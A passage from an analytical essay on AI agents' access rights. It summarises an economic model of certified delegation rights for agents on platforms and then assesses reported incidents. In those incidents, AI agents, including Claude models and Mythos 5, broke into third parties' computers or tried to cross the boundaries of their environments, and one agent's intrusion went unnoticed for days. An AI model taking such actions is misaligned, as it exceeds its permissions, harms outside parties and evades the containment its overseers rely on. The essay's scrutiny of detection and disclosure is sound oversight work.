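Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should have the final say in such disputes. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have an automated agent do what they may already do by hand. The agent acts in the account holder's name and gets no powers the account holder lacks, and the account holder can withdraw the authority at any time. The right wouldn't cover collecting data in bulk or bypassing security checks.

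Their model has three parties: a user, a company that makes agents, and a platform such as a shop or social network. Each has to invest before knowing exactly how the others will behave. The agent's maker, for example, pays to adapt its software to the platform. The parties then divide the gains using the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which they could join the deal.

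Suppose, for illustration, that the three parties can produce $90 million together. If the platform can block agents, the user and the agent's maker can produce nothing without it. Each party then adds the full $90 million in the two of six possible orders where it joins last, so each gets $30 million. If adapting the agent costs its maker $32 million, the maker won't do it, and everyone loses a worthwhile product. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

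Now suppose the law gives users a right to send agents, and that the user and the agent's maker can produce $60 million even if the platform refuses to cooperate. The platform adds $30 million when it joins last and nothing otherwise, for an average of $10 million. The other two get $40 million each, so adapting the agent is now profitable.

But the agent might also cause $15 million of harm to other customers, perhaps by leaking their data. Its maker could prevent this harm for $5 million, but has no reason to if it doesn't have to pay for the harm. Zhang and Xu therefore propose certification. A platform could not refuse a certified agent merely for being automated, but it could refuse an agent that didn't meet standards for security, record-keeping and the user's consent. In the example, the maker would spend $37 million to earn $40 million, and the total gain would rise from $43 million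 to $53 million.

| Who decides | What the agent's maker does | Total gain after costs and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Stays out | $0 |
| User | Adapts the agent but skips the safety work | $43 million |
| Platform, unless the agent is certified | Adapts the agent and does the safety work | $53 million |

The advantage depends on how much it costs to meet the standard. If certification cost $10 million instead of $5 million, the maker would lose money and stay out again. Platforms would have an incentive to lobby for expensive requirements, which large agent companies could afford more easily than small ones. Zhang and Xu also use illustrative numbers in their simulations, which show how certification could work but don't measure its benefits. They accept that platform control may be better where the main concern is other people's privacy, as on a social network.

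A certified delegation right would resemble a new standard form of property. Platforms could learn its conditions once instead of studying each agent's agreement with its user, and agents would have a reason to identify themselves. The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity is the only one here that a better-defined right could largely settle, because the two companies disagree about who may give permission. On Dorfman's view, a legislature would have to introduce the new right.

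### How much a handful of incidents can show

These cases are few and unusual. The Claude models were taking part in hacking exercises, so they had been asked to break into computers. Anthropic thinks similar behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. However, in Anthropic's simulated coding tasks outside security, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundaries of its working environment in 59% of runs, while the newer Mythos 5.1 never did. The incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August differs from the others because the institute had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes, so a faulty connection can't explain what the model did.

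Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies whose agents caused the incidents. These companies hold the transcripts, decide how much to publish, and have reputations to protect. An analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* suggested mockingly that the disclosure was also a way to boast. Anthropic's revised account is more critical of its models than the first, which makes it more credible. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, examine the incidents and interview employees.

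Companies can report only the incidents they notice. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed the January incident. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI didn't notice its agent's intrusion until well after others had contained it, according to unnamed sources cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

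Even a complete list of intrusions would not show how often agents respect property. The four Claude incidents involved seven runs, but dividing seven by 141,000 or 481 million would be misleading, because most runs probably never came across a stranger's computer that the model could have entered. A useful rate would require counting the times an agent found such a computer and left it alone. Anthropic searched for intrusions, so it did not count those cases.
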